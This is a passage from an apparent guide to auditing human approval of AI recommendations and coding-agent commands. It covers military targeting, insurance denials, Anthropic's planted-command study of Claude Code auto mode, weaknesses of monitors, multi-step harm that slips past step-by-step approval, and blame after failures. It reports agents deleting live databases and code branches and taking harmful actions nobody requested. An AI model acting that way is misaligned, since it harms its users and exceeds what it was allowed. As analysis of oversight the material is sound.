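Reports conflict on the part AI played. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude model was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. It also reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame for the mistake. Semafor's sources blamed humans, while the Bloomberg investigation that Torpey relayed attributed part of the failure to overreliance on Maven. These last two explanations are compatible,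 because relying too heavily on a tool is a human error that the tool can make more likely.

A thousand suggestions in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate can't be compared with the 20 seconds in the Lavender testimony, which is how long a person spent on a target. If 50 people had shared the work, each would have had 20 targets and, in a twelve-hour shift, 36 minutes per target. Planners may also have prepared some of the targets long before the war. There is still no public information on how long anyone spent on the school, or whether that person could have asked for more time.

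Semafor points out that a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target without comparing new satellite images with old ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested that comparison. An extra minute with the same outdated record would probably have changed nothing. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to order a new look at the site and had been allowed to hold back the target until the results came back.

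The changes since the strike are consistent with this. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that US Central Command has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently and that human commanders decide. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The officials and the witnesses could both be right if the commanders' control is nominal.

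### Insurance claims, job centres and immigration cases

Civilian organisations can also rush approvals, even without the time pressure of combat. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system that the US health insurer Cigna used to flag claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. Company doctors then signed off the refusals. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described submitting claims in batches of 50, which took about ten seconds, so most claims in a batch probably got no individual attention.

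Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for routine tests and that the patients had already received their treatment. Denying a claim after treatment doesn't withhold care, but it can leave the patient with the bill. The figures are from the past and may not describe how Cigna works now, but they are still a clear example of professionals signing off on decisions without using professional judgment, which they can't have had the chance to apply.

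The Polish case is older and involved much simpler software. From 2014, job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the computed profile. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in 0.58% of cases. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned the system in 2019.

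The low figure doesn't prove that the clerks were powerless, because a careful clerk would have changed about as many profiles if the program had been right 99.4% of the time. But nobody had shown that it was anywhere near that accurate, and researchers who studied the job centres gave other explanations, including too little time and fear of trouble with supervisors. An employer can change both of those, whereas a warning about automation bias would have changed neither.

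Software can also make it more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International published documents about a tool that the UK Home Office used to recommend how officials should handle immigration cases. Officials had to write an explanation only when they rejected a recommendation. The Home Office answered that the tool follows fixed rules and helps staff prioritise their work, and that a person reviews every recommendation. That review may well happen, but an official with a long queue saves several minutes each time she agrees with the tool, and over a year this is likely to affect some of her decisions.

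Requiring reasons only for refusing a tool's ranking may discourage bad changes, but it will also discourage good ones. The requirement is defensible because a manager who can override a ranking without explanation can favour a friend or reject everyone with a foreign name, and if the tool is more accurate than she is, most of her changes will make the result worse. An employer could instead ask for reasons for both accepting and refusing, or for neither, and have a colleague review a sample of both kinds of decision. A written reason for accepting should mention something specific, such as a job in the applicant's history, because people will soon start pasting "I agree with the tool".

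### How long proper checking would take

Before watching anyone approve proposals, an auditor can work out whether careful approval is possible. She needs to know how many proposals there are, how long a proper check takes and how much time the approver has.

Suppose the developer's coding agent raises 120 prompts in a four-hour session, or one every two minutes, and a proper check takes 30 seconds on average. Checking every prompt takes 120 × 30 = 3,600 seconds, or one hour, which is a quarter of her session. This is tolerable if the agent saves her more than an hour. Now suppose she runs several agents at once, each raising prompts at the same rate.

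| Agents running at once | Prompts in four hours | Time needed at 30 seconds each | Time per prompt if she can spare one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1 hour | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 240 | 2 hours | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 480 | 4 hours | 7.5 seconds |

With four agents, proper checking takes the entire four-hour session, and she can keep up only if the prompts arrive exactly one after another. This leaves no time for her to recall which agent is doing what. If each switch takes her ten seconds, the 480 prompts take five hours and twenty minutes. She can let the agents stand idle while they wait for her, or she can check less. Most people who started four agents to save time will probably check less.

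Thirty seconds is an average, and a good approver will give more time to the riskier commands. She might give five seconds to each of 110 harmless commands, which would leave about five minutes of the hour for each of the remaining ten, long enough to open the hosting company's control panel and look for a backup. So a log full of five-second approvals doesn't by itself prove that oversight was poor. An auditor should look at how long the developer took over the commands that could have done serious damage.

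The number of prompts matters more than her speed. If a well-chosen rule lets 100 of each agent's 120 commands run without asking, four agents raise only 80 prompts in total, and she has 45 seconds for each in an hour. Choosing the rule well is difficult, since the broad rules that many Claude Code users had written would have let the dangerous command through along with the file listings.

The manager's figures are worse. Say her next vacancy attracts 400 applicants, and she needs three minutes to read a file properly. Reading them all would take twenty hours, or two and a half working days. If her employer gives her one four-hour afternoon, she has 36 seconds per file. However well trained or conscientious she is, she can properly read at most 80 files in that time, a fifth of the total, and only if she leaves the other 320 unopened.

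She can still choose which fifth of the files to read. Instead of the 80 highest-ranked, she could read the top 40 and a random 40 of the other 360. If the tool has badly misjudged 18 of those 360 people, the random sample has a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of them. She would still have to recognise the mistake when she read the file, and she would correct it only for the few people in the sample. But finding one obviously good candidate near the bottom would give her a reason to stop and find out what the tool is doing before she signs off the other rejections.

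These calculations give an upper limit on how much careful checking is possible. They can show that careful checking is impossible, but when the approver has enough time, only measurement can show whether she uses it.

### Signs that an approver can refuse

An approver with plenty of time may still be unable to say no. Job descriptions nearly always give her the power to do so, which makes them poor evidence. An auditor can look for four more practical signs:

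- She has the authority to refuse without asking anyone, and the refusal holds. The best evidence is an occasion when she rejected something that her superior wanted and the rejection stood.
- She has an alternative to approving. The developer can tell the agent to try the change on a copy of the database, and the manager can send back the list or fill the vacancy from files she has read herself.
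- Delay carries no penalty. Nobody ranks approvers by how quickly they clear the queue, a request for another day moves the deadline, and a prompt that she doesn't answer stays unanswered instead of counting as consent.
- Refusing takes no more explanation than accepting, and no more clicks.

The sign that auditors probably overlook most often is whether the overseer has a workable alternative to approving. Suppose the shop is down, customers are complaining, and the agent proposes to rebuild the payment table. If the developer refuses, the shop stays down and she has to find another solution by herself. She will be strongly inclined to approve, even though she has the formal power to refuse. A tested backup and a colleague on call would make refusing much easier.

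If the agent responds to a refusal by proposing a slightly different command for the same purpose a minute later, the developer has to refuse every version, because one approval is enough for the agent to proceed. A useful gate lets her refuse the purpose as well as the command, for instance by ruling out any change to the payment records for the rest of the session.

Past refusals help to show that people can refuse, but a lack of refusals is hard to interpret. A team that has approved 5,000 commands and refused none may have an excellent agent, approvers who don't check the commands, or a boss who hates delays. Asking each approver separately what happened the last time someone refused will often help to distinguish these cases. If none of them can recall a refusal, the auditor can ask the team to have someone refuse an ordinary proposal on an ordinary day and note who, if anyone, complains.

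### When waiting also does harm

Slow approval also harms people. Hawley criticizes the Patriot, but he says that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators who insisted on checking each one would be overwhelmed, and the missiles would get through. He treats both too little trust in the machine and too much as real failures.

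The US military learned this soon after the second shootdown in 2003. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval. In Hawley's view, the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, and it was only luck that no more missiles came. A strict approval rule can therefore appear to work just because the system hasn't been needed.

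Civilian systems have emergencies too. If an intruder is copying the shop's customer records at three in the morning, an agent that disconnects the server at once does less harm than one that waits for the developer to wake up. Similarly, a bank may block a suspicious payment and ask the customer afterwards. Both actions are easy to reverse, while the harm they prevent is not, so the argument for acting first is strong. The argument is much weaker for deleting the server, because that is harder to reverse.

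Speed may also be justified for approvals but not for refusals. Cigna defended its system by saying that it sped up payment. That is a good reason to approve routine claims automatically, because a patient who gets her money today loses nothing if no doctor reviewed her claim, but it doesn't justify refusing claims just as quickly. An insurer could pay matching claims at once and give its doctors enough time to review the ones it intends to refuse, where their judgment can make a difference.

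Minab is harder to judge. Military planners can argue that speed matters on the first day of a war, because surprise is brief and any target they leave alone may be used to strike back. Even if they are right, their argument applies only to the hours in which the missiles flew. The building had stood there for years, and someone could have rechecked it in any quiet week before the war without delaying the attack. Similarly, the developer can test her backups on a calm morning, and then she needs far less time when the agent asks to change the payment table while the shop is down.

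The argument that delay can be harmful is weakest in hiring. An employer may lose a strong candidate by waiting a month, but rarely by giving the manager two more days, and the warehouse can usually manage until Wednesday. If the personnel department insists on having the list by five o'clock, the auditor should ask what would happen if it arrived late.

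## Fourth step: measure whether approval stops errors

An approver can have good information, enough time and the power to refuse, and still approve a command that wipes the database. The approval rate alone is nearly useless for measuring whether approval stops errors, though most auditors will look at it first because the software already logs every answer.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

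Suppose one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. A perfect reviewer refuses only that command, so her approval rate is 99.9%. A colleague who approves everything unread has a rate of 100%. The approval rate in the log therefore barely distinguishes a reviewer who stops every dangerous command from one who stops none.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many approve by reflex. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, put the figure at 93%. But users could approve 97% of prompts whether they catch every dangerous command or none. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, they refuse 30 in every 1,000, and at least 29 of those refusals must be for other reasons, perhaps because the users changed their minds or the command would take too long.

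Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This is better evidence of inattention, because it shows that users are willing to reject the agent's proposals. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, and most of the commands that carry out an approved plan should be acceptable. The contrast makes reflexive clicking more plausible, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approve.

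Good oversight can also be invisible in an approval log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or its target. Her approval rate is 100%, although she has prevented an error each time. To measure a reviewer's catch rate, somebody has to know which proposals were wrong, and the simplest way is to insert some wrong proposals deliberately.

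### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this through a research vendor, which ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

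The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

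A company that used both reviewers and stopped whatever either refused would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the automatic reviewer alone. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed, about 5%.

That 5% is lower than the testers' overall rate of 13.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the automatic reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to judge, so adding a person after the automatic reviewer protects less than the overall rate suggests. The size of this effect is uncertain because it rests on six refusals.

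The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop may be due to fatigue or habit, but people who approve quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been more careless from the start. If a developer answers 120 prompts in an afternoon, a command to wipe a database near the end would come in the range where testers stopped about 5% of dangerous commands.

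### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the product, so this result deserves the same caution as its figures on permission settings. The study's design is a bigger concern than chance, because with so many testers the 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate runs only from about 12% to 16%.

The testers were not working on their own projects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or short of time they are. Wiping a vendor's test environment probably feels less risky than wiping your own shop, so developers at work may catch more than 13.6%. But people tend to try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so developers facing subtler commands at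 work may catch less. The test results don't show which effect is larger.

The planted command may also have been easy for the automatic reviewer to catch, because this program checks partly whether the user authorised an action, and a command swapped in from outside is likely to look out of place. Anthropic had tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the program classified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

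Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the program. These percentages come from different versions and different errors, so they can't be ranked against each other. They show that a catch rate depends on the particular set of errors as much as on the reviewer.

The August study planted only one kind of error, a single command that was dangerous by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with harm that builds up over several permitted steps. An agent might copy the shop's payment records into a reports folder and publish the folder two hours later. Someone who approves one action at a time can find each step reasonable.

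A catch rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous action by blocking all actions. Anthropic's account of the August study gives no false-alarm rate for either side. In the earlier tests, the automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own use. That rate is low, but if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as before, then among 10,000 actions the program would block about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Fewer than one block in five would be right, and a person who reviewed the blocks would soon get used to overruling them.

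The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm one action after another, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database counted as 7. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions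 in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but it covers only flagged sessions, and the flagging may work differently in the two modes. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. The company doesn't give the numbers that would rule this out.

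Users also chose their mode, so someone working on a live payment system may have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous. A harmful command in a manual session may never have produced a prompt, because many users had written rules that let commands run without one. The figures are consistent with the trial but would not be convincing without it.

### Human oversight of government algorithms

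Public agencies relied on human approval of machine recommendations before coding agents existed. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably do what any of the policies require.

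In the research Green cites, people sometimes trust an algorithm too much and sometimes override it wrongly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also mentions a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using a child welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors.

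Green's other charge is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, but relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify the changes. The court trusted judges to catch mistakes, and so avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

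Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. Researchers would test the oversight first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green would presume that human oversight doesn't work unless the agency shows otherwise.

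Walter (2023) reached much the same conclusion in a policy brief on the AI Act, arguing that human overseers should be used only where they have been proven effective for the given case. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for the Act to require such tests, but the Act still does not. The article acknowledged that oversight sometimes succeeds, as when people take over from a self-driving car in danger. But in an experiment by the same team, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

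Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency, because it chooses the algorithm and can run a trial, while a defendant can do neither. His conclusion about what people can do is harder to extend to every approval gate, because much of his evidence concerns predictions, and a judge can't check today whether a defendant will offend next year. Jarmak notes that someone who reviews code can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the merge. The courtroom failures are therefore a good reason to test a developer's approval step, but they don't determine the result.

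No catch rate can answer Green's further objection, which resembles the political claim about weapons, that even perfect oversight would legitimise an unjust system.

### Professionals and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run the kind of experiment Green wants, though with an invented tool. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and the "fair" models left both out.

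In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers paid each professional according to the performance of one of the people they chose. The researchers also told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

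The warning made no visible difference. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, whichever model they had. Professionals without advice tended to favour women and Germans. The generic models favoured men and Germans, and professionals who received their advice also favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. Advice from the fair models removed the gender gap but not the difference by nationality.

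The fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious about gender. It describes the overall gap as smaller with either kind of model and finds the reversal against women among male professionals.

These professionals went against clear recommendations about 45% of the time, so an approval log would have made their judgment look independent. But overriding the advice did not improve their choices. With or without advice, personnel staff picked people who had solved about 60 sums, which is no better than picking at random. If they had always followed the generic model, the people they picked would have averaged 65 sums, and with the fair model 61. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, and not as automation bias. An auditor should therefore be as wary of a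 55% approval rate as of a 97% rate.

The task was artificial, because the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, such as age, income and an interview score, and had no application to read. The models' advantage may be overstated, because Gaudeul and colleagues did not test the models on a separate set of people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a manager who reads whole files, but fairly good evidence about one who compares short summaries with a score attached. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

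Questionnaires would not have revealed the problem. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and that participants rated the fair and the generic models as equally fair.

### A trial with everyday tasks

An August 2026 trial found much better human performance than Anthropic did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

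The 34 people who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. For another 44 people, a model sorted the actions first. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached, so no overreaching action ran without a person's approval. These users approved 46% of the overreaching actions.

The remaining 35 people first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Comparisons with this group are less reliable because Yan assigned the later recruits only to it. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

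Several differences could explain why Yan's participants caught about 60% and Anthropic's testers 13.6%. Yan described every action in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to what a developer faces.

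The result also depends on what counts as an error. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action, 30 allowed the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but few people would mind it. Excluding the call raises their catch rate from about 60% to 68%.

### A protocol for a seeded test

In a seeded test, the auditor slips known errors into ordinary work and counts how many the approver stops. The auditor should first check that refusing a proposal prevents it from running, since Jarmak found that scripts could bypass her own approval queue. To check this, the auditor can refuse a few harmless proposals in a test environment and see whether they run anyway.

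Past incidents are the best source of errors to plant. Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. A test with several kinds of error will be more informative than one that repeats the most obvious kind.

| Kind of case | Coding agent | Ranking tool |
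|---|---|---|
| Plainly wrong | A command that deletes every database | A list that rejects everyone over fifty |
| Right action, wrong object | Deleting "shop_test" when that name leads to the live shop | One applicant's score beside another's name |
| Beyond the request | Emailing all customers about the double charges | A ranking for a job that the manager didn't ask about |
| Harm over several steps | Copying payment records to a folder, then publishing the folder | Three filters that together remove nearly every parent who took a career break |
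| Harmless but alarming | Deleting a temporary copy called "customers_final" | A low rank for someone without a licence that the job requires |

The harmless cases show whether approvers can tell good proposals from bad ones or just refuse whatever looks frightening. For every other case, two experienced people should agree beforehand that it is an error and that an approver could find it with the information and time she normally has. Otherwise approvers may score low because the screen doesn't show them enough information or the schedule doesn't give them enough time.

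The test must not cause the harm it is meant to detect. For the coding agent, the company can limit the change to the text of a prompt, as in Anthropic's study. For the ranking tool, it can use invented applications and remove them before anyone makes a decision, so no real applicant loses a place. Staff should know that tests take place but not when. The planted cases should be rare, because approvers who see an error in every third prompt will look harder than usual, and they should arrive at random times, including late in long sessions.

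**How many cases.** Suppose a company plants 100 errors and its developers catch 80. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or roughly 72% to 88%. That is precise enough to be useful. If the developers caught 16 of 20, the interval would run from about 58% to 92%, using a formula better suited to small samples, and the company could hardly tell a good gate from a mediocre one. Even developers who catch 30 out of 30 could still be missing almost one error in ten.

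A team of ten developers could reach 100 cases in ten weeks with one planted error per person per week. If each developer answers 120 prompts a day, that is one planted error in about 600 prompts. Spreading the cases over the team matters because 100 errors shown to one person measure only how well that person catches errors. The interval also assumes the answers are independent, so with only a few approvers the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

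A manager who fills five vacancies a year will never see 100 planted errors. The maker of the ranking tool could run the test with managers from many of its customers. It has a reason to, because the AI Act will require it to document that people can oversee the tool effectively. An employer could still plant a few errors to see whether its managers do much worse than those in the maker's test.

Jarmak warns that a track record describes one configuration and may no longer hold after a new model version or a changed prompt. A company should therefore repeat the test after any such change, and also when approvers take on more work or the software begins to request approval for different actions. Between tests, it can keep planting errors at a low rate and calculate the catch rate every quarter, with separate figures for early and late in a session. The planted errors may themselves keep approvers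 alert. If so, the catch rate will probably fall if the company stops planting them.

The company should set the pass mark before the test, based on how much damage it can bear. If its agents attempt about 50 seriously dangerous commands a year, and it can recover from ten of them using backups, the approval step has to catch at least 80%. Catching 80 out of 100 in the test would then be a failure, because the true rate could easily be 72%. To be reasonably sure of 80%, the developers would have to catch about 88 of the 100.

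Under Green's presumption, an inconclusive result also counts as a failure. This seems right wherever a company relies on the approval step as a safeguard, though it makes some claims almost impossible to support. To show that approvers miss fewer than 1% of errors, a company would need to plant about 300 errors and have the approvers catch every one. For an error that would close the shop for good, no realistic test can justify relying on the approval step alone.

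An approval step can reach its pass mark and still fail in two other ways. The approvers may refuse harmless cases nearly as often as planted errors, which would mean they aren't distinguishing between them. Or they may catch almost no errors that the company's other checks miss. The company can test for this second failure by running the same planted errors through those checks and drawing up the same kind of table as for Anthropic's testers. The EDPS asks for oversight that improves decisions, and a gain of 0.6 percentage points would barely count as that.

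For the ranking tool, the auditor can have experienced recruiters read a sample of complete files without seeing the scores. The auditor can then compare their judgments with the tool's list and the list the manager signed. If the signed list is no closer to the recruiters' judgments than the tool's list is, the manager's approval has failed the test, even if she moved half the names.

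## Fifth step: find out who will be blamed when approval fails

Developers who catch 88 of 100 planted errors will miss some real ones too. If a missed error wipes the shop's database, somebody will find the developer's name next to "allow" in the log and be tempted to stop looking. An auditor can work out beforehand whether blaming that developer would be fair.

### How blame reaches the nearest human

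The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that people who operate automated systems can similarly protect the technology's reputation, by taking the blame when a system they have limited control over fails.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had also put up with clogged filters for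 weeks and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled and began to fall. Its wings met the air at such an extreme angle that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

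Elish's best explanation of how this happens is based on how autopilots are certified. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot can't recover the plane in that time, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. An approval gate can work the same way. If the specification requires an agent to ask before it deletes anything, the agent meets it by asking, even if the developer had no way to judge whether to approve. Tesla suggested something close to an approval gate in 2015, in which drivers would use the turn signal to approve each automated lane change.

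The operator isn't always blamed. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault, and that the technician could not have seen the fault. Approvers are in a worse position than that technician. The log shows immediately who approved the command, and because the command was on the screen, anyone can claim that the approver should have noticed the problem.

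Elish chose cases that fit her concept and relied heavily on American press coverage, so her cases show how blame can shift but not how often it does. She acknowledges that the Air France pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover. People in a moral crumple zone may have made real mistakes, but it is unfair that others who had as much control or more escape attention.

A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap, the term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for cases where nobody can fairly be blamed because a learning machine behaved in a way nobody could predict or control. In a moral crumple zone, other people do deserve some of the blame. The rejection of the applicant who ran a hospital kitchen leaves no responsibility gap, because an engineer chose to count only warehouse and logistics jobs as relevant. The manager who signed the list becomes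 the crumple zone if the employer blames her for the rejection.

### What the Patriot inquiries concluded

The inquiries into the two aircraft that Patriot missiles shot down in 2003 treated the crews better than Elish's cases would suggest. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the first inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, had followed the rules of engagement. Most of the eight contributory factors the board of inquiry listed resulted from earlier decisions by other people. The software's criteria for recognising a radar-homing missile covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification transponder also had a fault its crew didn't know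 about.

US Central Command put more emphasis on the transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The second case, the Navy F-18, was more contentious. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews had done as the Army had trained them. The recommendation apparently came to nothing. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the public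 summary gave no details. Outsiders therefore could not judge how serious the violations were.

The accounts also differ on what the director did. In the Post's report of the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the director only ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the automatic mode then launched the missiles. Both may describe the same order, but the director looks far more culpable in the first version. A log that records only "launch authorised" would support that version.

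The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked at the whole system. The army had set up Patriot to run largely automatically, as a heavy missile attack would require, and had trained operators to trust it. But during the invasion, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The electronic identification system had also performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. Giving them more control without those changes would mainly have made them easier to blame.

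Unlike the early press coverage of Three Mile Island, these inquiries took more than a year, and the British board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. They moved blame away from the crews, but the published summaries don't identify anyone who answered for the broad criteria or the missing equipment. An organisation can spread blame over so many causes that nobody has to answer for any of them.

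### The safety driver in Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against Vasquez. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

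When Elish published her paper, it was still unclear whether Vasquez would face charges. Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. That November, the National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

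Vasquez was the only one punished under criminal law, and she bears some responsibility because watching the road was her job. But Uber had more ways to prevent the death than she did. It could have left the Volvo's automatic braking on, kept the second person it used to put in each test car, or checked whether its drivers were watching the road.

### When a coding agent deletes the data

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

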